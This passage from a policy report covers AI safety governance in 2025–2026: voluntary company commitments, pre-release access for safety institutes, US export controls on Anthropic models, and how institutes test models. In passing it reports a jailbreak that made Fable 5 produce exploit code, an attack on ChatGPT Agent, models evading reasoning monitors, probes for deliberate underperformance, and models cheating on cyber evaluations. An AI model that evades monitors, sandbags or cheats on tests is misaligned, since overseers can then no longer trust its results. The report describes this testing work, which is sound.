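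These numbers help explain Michael Geist's privacy objection to mandatory police reporting. Geist (2026) argued in March that such a duty would also encourage more corporate surveillance. If a law punished companies for missing an attacker but not for reporting an innocent person, a cautious company would have good reason to send every alarm to the police. In the example, about 10,000 people who had been writing a crime novel, researching a massacre or venting about an employer could end up in police files. Officers would have to look into about 1,000 people for each one planning an attack. To find any attackers, the company would have to scan the conversations of all 10 million users.

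Geist also explained that Canada's failed online harms bill had expressly exempted private communications and proactive monitoring. The government added those protections after critics attacked an earlier proposal for encouraging platforms to monitor users and report them quickly to the police. He thought extending the law to chatbots would mean removing these protections. In a 24 February memo to Solomon and Marc Miller, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes of McGill University instead urged immediate action to bring chatbots under the law.

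The main reply to Geist is that the detector's alarms need not go straight to the police. OpenAI already has human reviewers decide whether a flagged account merits a referral. Suppose the reviewers in the example recognise 90% of the flagged planners and clear 99% of the flagged harmless users.

| Stage | Users planning violence | Other users | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1 million |
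| After the detector | About 10 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| After human review | About 9 | About 100 | About 1 in 12 |

The police would receive about 109 referrals instead of 10,000. But company employees would still have read the private conversations of about 10,000 harmless people, so human review is a better answer to the objection about flooding the police than to the one about surveillance.

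The reply works best for cases like Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had already detected, reviewed and banned the account. A legal duty to report only accounts that a company had already banned for violent content would not have required OpenAI to monitor anyone else. Geist's objection remains strong against a law that made companies search for dangerous users or punished them for failing to find one. Even the narrow duty could lead a company to report too many of the users it banned, or to review fewer accounts so that it had less to report.

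Geist proposed an AI transparency act. Under such a law, or a voluntary commitment, a company could publish how many users its detector flagged, how many its staff reviewed and how many they referred to the police. If the police also reported how many referrals led them to a real threat, outsiders could estimate how often the company's referrals were mistaken. Such figures would not show how often the detector missed dangerous users. An outside tester could estimate that rate by running the detector on invented conversations, though real attackers may write differently. In her letter, O'Leary promised only to keep analysing "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement".

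### What companies have promised together

Companies have also made joint pledges, some with firm deadlines and others with none.

| Text | Companies | Dates | What an outsider could check most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | No deadlines | Whether a company pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Safety framework due by February 2025 | Whether a company has published a framework |
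| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | December 2026 and January 2027, added after signing | Whether a company has hired an auditor |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 or 10, depending on the list | No deadlines | Whether a company can demonstrate a shutdown mechanism |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No official list | No deadlines | Nothing specific |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect model weights. They also promised to reward outsiders who found vulnerabilities, help people identify AI-generated content and report what their models could and could not do. Finally, they promised to research risks to society and use AI to work on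 problems such as climate change.

The July version of the commitments applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. A smaller company's new flagship could therefore be covered by the September version but not the July one. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force, but the White House set up no system for monitoring compliance.

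At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The deadline made the Seoul commitments easier to check than the 2023 text. However, companies chose their own thresholds, so a company could meet the deadline with a lenient framework.

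According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the 2026 White House accord is formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It had no deadlines when the companies signed it in September; those came out of a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Besides hiring an auditor, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. By the same date, it is only to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance, so a company that tries to hold the meeting and fails has still met the commitment.

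In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the deadlines "binding" but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan more accurately describes the pledges as voluntary.

### The Paris and Dumfries House texts

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. Official copies of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits one company, Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements, which may explain the extra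 governments but not the missing company. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The wording also varies between copies. In the Dutch copy and the one published by the French presidency (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026), the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian copy omits verification.

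The developers' most concrete promise is to install mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. A verifier could ask for a demonstration, although the declaration does not specify how quickly a shutdown must take effect. The developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise on independent evaluation is much weaker, because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows little outside testing could therefore keep the promise without allowing more.

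In some of the declaration's firmest language, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but this promise has little effect in a country without such standards. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Both would make models easier to compare, but the declaration sets no deadline for either. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement mechanisms, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits.

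Governments made promises in Paris too, including secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers at AI companies. Each government could make the whistleblower promise checkable by naming the office that will receive the reports and the date that office will open.

The Dumfries House Principles are much more general. King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks and published them on 4 December. Under the principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026).

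It is unclear which companies have promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), names these companies among the contributors but has no list of signatories.

The foundation intended the principles to set out human values and limits against which people could judge their choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system, so judging them as a list of commitments would be a little unfair. A minister could still use them by asking a company which of its practices make a model "transparent by design" and what evidence it can show. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said at the launch that turning the principles into practice would require clarity about who is accountable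 at each stage of an AI system's life, from design to decommissioning.

### Evidence on compliance

Wang and colleagues examined all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments. They took the wording of their 30 questions from the commitments, with two to seven questions for each. On protecting model weights, for example, they asked whether a company had cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff could access them. A company scored one point if its own public documents showed it had done what the question described, and zero otherwise. The researchers counted information available by the end of 2024.

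The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks, which suggests that companies could keep most of the promises and publish the evidence.

Companies scored unusually poorly on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Of the 16 companies, 11 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. A zero can mean that a company neglected security or that it kept its precautions secret, perhaps for good reasons. Some of the 11 also largely do not develop models, so the commitment hardly suited them.

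The researchers could assess only what companies disclosed, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to disclose it. The scores may therefore be too low for a careful but secretive company. They may also be too high for a company that describes good practices without following them, because the researchers did not inspect anything inside the companies. The scores also do not measure whether the commitments changed what companies did, since a company could earn points for work it would have done anyway. The study is good evidence that the public could not verify much of what the companies had promised, but weaker evidence of how many promises they broke.

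The closest figure for Seoul is Bengio and colleagues' count of 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The count covers the whole year and includes updates, so it does not show how many companies met the deadline. Those that met it did not always make a substantial commitment. xAI published a draft in time for the February summit, but it applied only to future models. The company then missed its own deadline for the final version, which it published in August.

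Two disputes in 2025 concerned safety reports, the documents in which companies describe a model's risks and how they tested it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. It defended the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Critics had reason to complain in both cases, since people were already using the models. But the companies could defend themselves because they were free to decide what counted as a release or a frontier model. A commitment to publish a safety report before the public can use any new model, whatever the company calls it, would have left much less room for argument.

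*Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, carried by Digital Journal, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first in a think tank's twice-yearly safety ranking in July 2026, but that the think tank found the industry as a whole was failing to combat "existential" threats. Safety rankings and compliance studies can rate the same company differently, because a company that promised very little could keep every promise and still be unsafe, while one with ambitious commitments could break several and still be safer than its competitors.

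## Getting access to a model before release

A safety institute that cannot demand access to a model usually gets it through a written agreement with the developer, such as a memorandum of understanding. The US centre signed its first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. These agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release reviews by the US government in May 2026. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) mentions this arrangement as the American counterpart to British testing.

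### What an access agreement covers

The institute and the developer have to agree on which models the institute will receive, how long before release, and how much help the developer will give. The developer will want strict security, since a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. It will also want the institute to keep information about unreleased products confidential. The institute needs to be free to tell ministers, and preferably the public, what it found.

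Anthropic published promises on several of these points in *Redeploying Fable 5*, a post of 30 June 2026 about its dealings with the US government. The post covers much of what an agreement would, but it is not the text of one. In the post, "jailbreak" means a technique for getting around a model's safeguards.

| Subject | Anthropic's promise | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security | Who decides whether a model qualifies |
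| Timing | Early access, before broad release | The number of days |
| Material | The model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers | Whether testers may examine the weights or internal documents |
| After release | Notice of significant jailbreaks, and new safeguards for the government to test | The deadline for giving notice |
| Resources | A "significant" allocation of computing power for government testing and research | The amount |
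| Publication | Advance copies of Anthropic's own threat reports for the government | Whether testers may publish their findings |

Nobody could easily show that Anthropic had broken its promise on timing, because a few days of access would arguably keep it. The promise to share safeguards as well as models is more valuable, because a tester who receives only the model can learn what it can do, but not how well the finished product prevents misuse.

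Both sides gain from such an arrangement. Officials get time to repair weaknesses in government and critical computer systems before attackers can use a new model to find them. The developer gets help from specialists with secret knowledge and can cite any favourable result. In the same post, Anthropic reported that researchers at the US centre had tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic was describing a test of its own product, so the judgement would carry more weight in a report from the centre itself.

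### The order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order on frontier AI would turn these company-by-company arrangements into a common process. According to *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, he had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but decided not to because he feared it would harm American competitiveness. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing.

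Under the order's final text, officials set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" through a classified benchmarking process. The order gives no figure for computing power or test scores, so a developer has to ask whether a new model qualifies. The threshold concerns only cyber abilities and leaves out biological and chemical weapons.

The White House put three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency). They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through NIST). NIST, the US centre's parent body, therefore has only an advisory role on paper, but in practice the centre tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models that summer.

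The government's 30-day window closes when the model goes to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. Lawyers and journalists, including in Crowell & Moring's summary and The Next Web's article, have often described the window as the 30 days before public release. The partners would use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't limit how long they may have it before the public does, so a developer that followed the whole process might wait well over 30 days to launch.

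The clause ruling out mandatory licensing does not prevent a department from using its existing powers under other laws, and a later section of the order expressly preserves those powers. A developer also could not sue the government for breaking the order, because the text creates no enforceable rights.

President Biden's order of October 2023, which Trump rescinded, required developers of some very large models to notify the government before training them and to share the results of safety tests. Crowell & Moring point out that it did not encourage developers to hand over the models themselves. Trump's order does encourage this, but it doesn't require developers to do anything.

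### The unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework that would put the order into effect. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the deadline but did not publish the framework. The order makes the benchmarks classified, but not the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that a White House official told Axios that just because documents were unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

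The public therefore knows only what the framework is supposed to contain. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), observers expected it to include a procedure for deciding which models it covers and rules for the government's early access, including rules on confidentiality, intellectual property, cybersecurity and the risk of leaks or theft by insiders.

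On 4 August the White House briefed companies on the framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present, and that smaller developers were unhappy. Companies that were not invited could not read the framework. According to Forlini (2026), its details are known only to a select group of companies that may choose to take part.

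There is a good case for keeping the benchmarks secret, because a published list of cyber tests could give attackers ideas and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker, since a start-up could learn how many days to allow for a review, or which office to call, without learning anything useful for an attack. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it remained unreleased by mid-October.

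### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The government did not use the voluntary process for its first major intervention after the order. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The rule applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

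The government had used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that it does not publish them. A ban on access by every foreign national, however, was unprecedented.

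The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets officials require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

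Both grounds are open to challenge. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Users of Fable 5 also sent requests to a model on a remote server and got answers back, without receiving a copy of it. Commerce had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. The rule on military intelligence applies to specific countries, whereas the letter covered Canadians and Britons as well as Russians.

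An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls within weeks, which may have left a court with little reason to rule on them. If so, Commerce could send a similar letter without a court having decided whether the first was lawful.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. It later emerged that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw.

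In its post of 30 June, Anthropic argued that this finding was minor. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the controls kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the government has not published its own assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew of something more serious.

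Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

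The episode casts doubt on whether pre-release testing protects a developer from later intervention. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. One report from another company outweighed that work within three days. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this to happen through a transparent process set out in statute.

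### The hold on GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

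OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to roughly 20 partners (Quartz, 2026). Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. But Sam Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

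The US centre tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company.

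| Model | What the US government did | Could the company lawfully refuse? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Required a licence for foreign access, 12 June | No | Unavailable to everyone until 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Required a licence for foreign access, 12 June | No | Unavailable until 26 June, when some US organisations regained it |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited launch, June | Yes | About 20 partners until 9 July |
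| Mythos 5.1 | Asked companies to withhold new models from the UK institute, September | Yes | No British testing before release |

### How voluntary the arrangement proved

The official was right that no statute or order obliged OpenAI to wait, and nobody has published evidence of an explicit threat. OpenAI also began discussing the model with the administration before the action against Anthropic, so fear alone does not explain its cooperation.

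Refusing would still have been very risky. Two days before the preview, Altman spoke about GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" it, in Axios's words. Less than two weeks earlier, Lutnick had signed the letter that took a competitor's flagship model off the market. OpenAI wrote publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and people defending computer systems. The company complied anyway, calling complying the strongest path to a wider release.

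Critics on the left and the right drew the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from a right-leaning technology group, describes the result as a de facto licensing regime. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from a liberal research group, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Its author, Adam Conner, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of authority from Congress, which would let a president delay one company's model but not a favoured rival's.

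"Licensing" is somewhat too strong a word for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI would not have broken the law by launching without permission. The term fits Fable 5 and Mythos 5 better, since Anthropic did need an export licence to serve foreigners. More accurately, the summer's process was voluntary but ran alongside a legal power that officials had just shown they were willing to use. That power makes each new request harder to refuse, even if nobody mentions it.

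Official labels are little help in judging how binding such arrangements are. On 9 October the White House's AI task force announced that companies had to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, and called this an obligation. Its statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

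### The dispute over British testing

When the American framework was new, nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner. Axios asked the British government in August, seven weeks before the question became urgent, and got no reply.

The UK institute helped test Fable 5 before its launch in June, but did not receive Mythos 5.1, a later model, before Anthropic released it. In its announcement, Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and promised to work with the US government on extending access to international partners.

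On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The reports do not establish when the office made the request, but Anthropic already appeared to be following it.

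A senior American official explained that the administration wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners, and wanted to go first "because they're American companies". This makes some sense, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands, and every additional organisation that holds it could leak it. But the UK institute is a government tester with years of experience handling unreleased models, and British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones. Withholding the model from the institute left Britain less time to prepare.

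The official also said that the policy had been for the United States to review every new frontier model first. British and American testers worked on Fable 5 in the same weeks, so if the policy existed in June, it must have been looser, perhaps requiring only that the Americans start first.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. The White House did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The firmest confirmation came the next day, when Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its early access. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited the meeting of ministers and technology executives that King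 Charles had hosted in September.

Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Stan quotes no written guarantee from either government. So far, the evidence shows only that the companies have permission to share their models. Reports of the reversal do not make clear whether the institute then received Mythos 5.1, and public reporting has not yet established which later releases it tested in advance.

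### What an institute gives up for access

The British dispute showed that an institute can lose access to a model even when it has good relations with the developer. Anthropic had cooperated with the institute a few months earlier and gave no sign of wanting to stop. The institute lost access because a third party with more influence over Anthropic asked the company to withdraw it.

Agreements with more developers would give an institute only partial protection. If one of five partners withdraws for its own reasons, the institute can continue with the other four. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI are all American, and a single White House office could make the same request of all five at once. An agreement with a European developer such as Mistral would survive that request, but it would not help the institute learn what Mythos can do.

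It also makes sense for an institute to start with few developers, because each new model takes scarce staff time to test and the most capable ones come from a handful of companies. But the process may come to suit those companies. The large developers that attended the August meeting can plan their launches around the framework, while a smaller developer may build a model that crosses the cyber threshold without knowing what officials will expect. An institute can reduce this problem by publishing a standard agreement that any developer may sign, even if the institute has time to test only some of the models.

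The timing of access involves a different trade-off. If an institute finds a fault several weeks before launch, there is a real chance of getting it fixed, because the developer can still retrain the model or rebuild its safeguards. But the developer may also change the model after the tests, so the institute may have tested a version that nobody uses. Late access avoids that problem but puts pressure on the institute to approve the model, because the company has by then announced a date and promised the product to customers. The US centre avoided some of this pressure with GPT-5.6 by testing during a limited preview, which was possible only because the White House had already persuaded OpenAI to hold the wider launch.

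An institute should ask for an early version, the final version and continued access after release. The bypass in Fable 5 was discovered only after the launch, despite the earlier testing. Continued access also allows the institute to check a repair, as the US centre did with Anthropic's new classifier. But the more access it asks for, the more it will rely on the company's engineers and computing power. An institute with its own computing budget can continue its work if the company's help becomes slow or comes with conditions.

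If a developer withdraws early access to a public product, the institute can still buy a subscription and begin testing on launch day. It cannot do this for models like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. The most dangerous models are the most likely to have restricted releases, so an institute most needs the developer's consent to test those models.

Developers usually consent only if the institute agrees to secrecy, and much of that secrecy is reasonable. They will not hand over unreleased models to an institute that might reveal their plans, and nobody benefits if testers publish a working jailbreak. But an institute can keep a model's details confidential without hiding whether it tested the model. It could insist on publishing, after each release, the date it received the model, the version it tested and how long it had. If a developer had refused access,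 the institute could publish that too. None of this would help an attacker or a competitor much, and the British public would have learned that testing had stopped sooner than it did through Politico's sources.

An agreement could also require the developer to tell the institute promptly if another government asks it to delay or withhold a model. Such a clause would have given ministers in London a written record of the White House's request and a chance to object before the release, though it would not have made Anthropic defy the request. A British law giving the institute a right to the model would bind the company more firmly, but Anthropic could then face contradictory demands from two governments, and only the US government can take its models off the market worldwide.

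## What a safety institute can test in a model

A safety institute with access only to the public version of a chatbot can test how it responds to ordinary users, but not what the model would do for a thief who stole a copy or a customer who got past the filters. Testers need more access to answer those questions, and their tests must be well designed before anyone should rely on the results.

### Access levels

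The lowest level of access is the public product. Any tester with a subscription can check whether the finished system, with all its safeguards working, helps someone who makes a harmful request. The US centre worked partly at this level in 2025 when it tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the centre used early access to learn how the system worked and then attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws and built an attack that succeeded about half the time and could have let an intruder impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

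The next level is a version without safeguards. When a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, a tester cannot tell whether it is able to. Testers can find out by using a "helpful-only" version, from which the developer has removed some or all of the trained refusals. OpenAI gave the UK institute such versions in 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded.

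As a trusted tester, the UK institute can also switch off some of the filters that screen a model's conversations, and did so for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026. A model without filters may still refuse requests because of its training, so testers should record which protections were missing.

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Testers who can read these steps can investigate why a model succeeded or failed, and may discover that it misunderstood the task or hit a fault in the test. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that staff used software to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that reasoned about underperforming on purpose, and found none. OpenAI has also let the institute read the reasoning of the separate AI systems that monitor ChatGPT for misuse, which helped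 testers find weaknesses faster. Written reasoning may become less useful, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's newest models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mainly when testers told them to try.

A tester with permission to retrain a model can investigate what someone else could turn it into. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on chosen examples. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. The UK institute can retrain open models freely but often has no permission to fine-tune closed ones, so it warns that it may underestimate their abilities. In October 2026 the institute reported that removing dangerous material from the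 training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning could weaken it.

The highest level of access covers the model's weights and internal activity. A tester with the weights can run the model on its own computers, where the developer cannot watch the test or change the model halfway through. The tester can also look inside the model for signs of behaviour that its answers do not reveal. The UK institute has built "deception probes", small AI systems trained to recognise deliberate underperformance from a model's internal activity. They worked well on small models but less well on a larger one doing a more complicated task.

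Institutes are known to have had access to model weights mainly for open-weight models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published lists of what they had shared with institutes. The lists include internal policies, safeguard designs and the scores that filters assigned to requests, but not weights. The UK institute confirmed that it had received "non-public tooling and safeguard details" from both companies.

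Less is public about other institutes. In a 2025 joint exercise, Singapore's institute led the part on AI agents that might commit fraud or leak sensitive information, and the UK institute led the part on cybersecurity. The participants tested open and closed models on tasks from public collections, which would not have required special access.

### How a test works

In April 2026 the UK institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an account of its pre-release test of an early model in Anthropic's Mythos family. The test is a good example of the usual procedure.

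Testers first have to choose a narrow risk. "AI could help hackers" is too broad to test. The institute asked whether the model could take over a company's network without human help once it had a way in. A testable version of Solomon's request to the Canadian institute would have been to measure how often ChatGPT gives practical help to a user who describes plans to kill people.

The next step is to build tasks. The institute used "The Last Ones", the previously described 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. It also used "capture-the-flag" problems, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, and said it could not be sure about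 well-defended ones.

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the best earlier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Human baselines, such as the 20 hours a skilled hacker would need for the whole attack, are often less precise than they appear. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute says it timed experts on just over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

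Testers then try to get the model's best performance, because a real attacker would. They give it tools, clear instructions and enough time, which they usually measure in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt and was still improving at that limit. In an earlier experiment, the institute spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model, which raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model itself. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that larger computing budgets raised success rates by up to 25% in tests on seven benchmarks.

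A tester that keeps raising the token limit cannot easily compare this year's models with last year's. To compare models over time, the UK institute limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens and accepts that the results understate what the newest models can do. Ideally, an institute should report both the result under a fixed limit and the highest performance it could get.

Scoring is simple when a computer can check whether the model found the hidden text. The institute often uses other AI models to grade written answers, such as a plan for a laboratory experiment, and it has to check their grading too. It also reads records of what models did, because a software fault in the test can make a capable model fail. Models can also get the right answer by cheating. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

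The last step is to state the uncertainty, which is often large because long tests are expensive and testers can run only a few.

### What ten attempts can establish

Mythos Preview completed the whole network attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. The best single estimate of its success rate is 30%, but ten attempts are too few to fix the rate closely. A common way to calculate the plausible range is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the range are:

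(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the range is (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, it narrows to about 22% to 40%.

The UK institute has since reported results on the same network for several other models, including a later version of Mythos Preview. The ranges below come from the same formula.

| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Plausible success rate |
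|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 2% to 40% |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| Best result reported by July 2026 | 7 | 40% to 89% |

The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the first, but the two ranges overlap considerably. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The later version also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", that no model had finished before, which suggests a real improvement.

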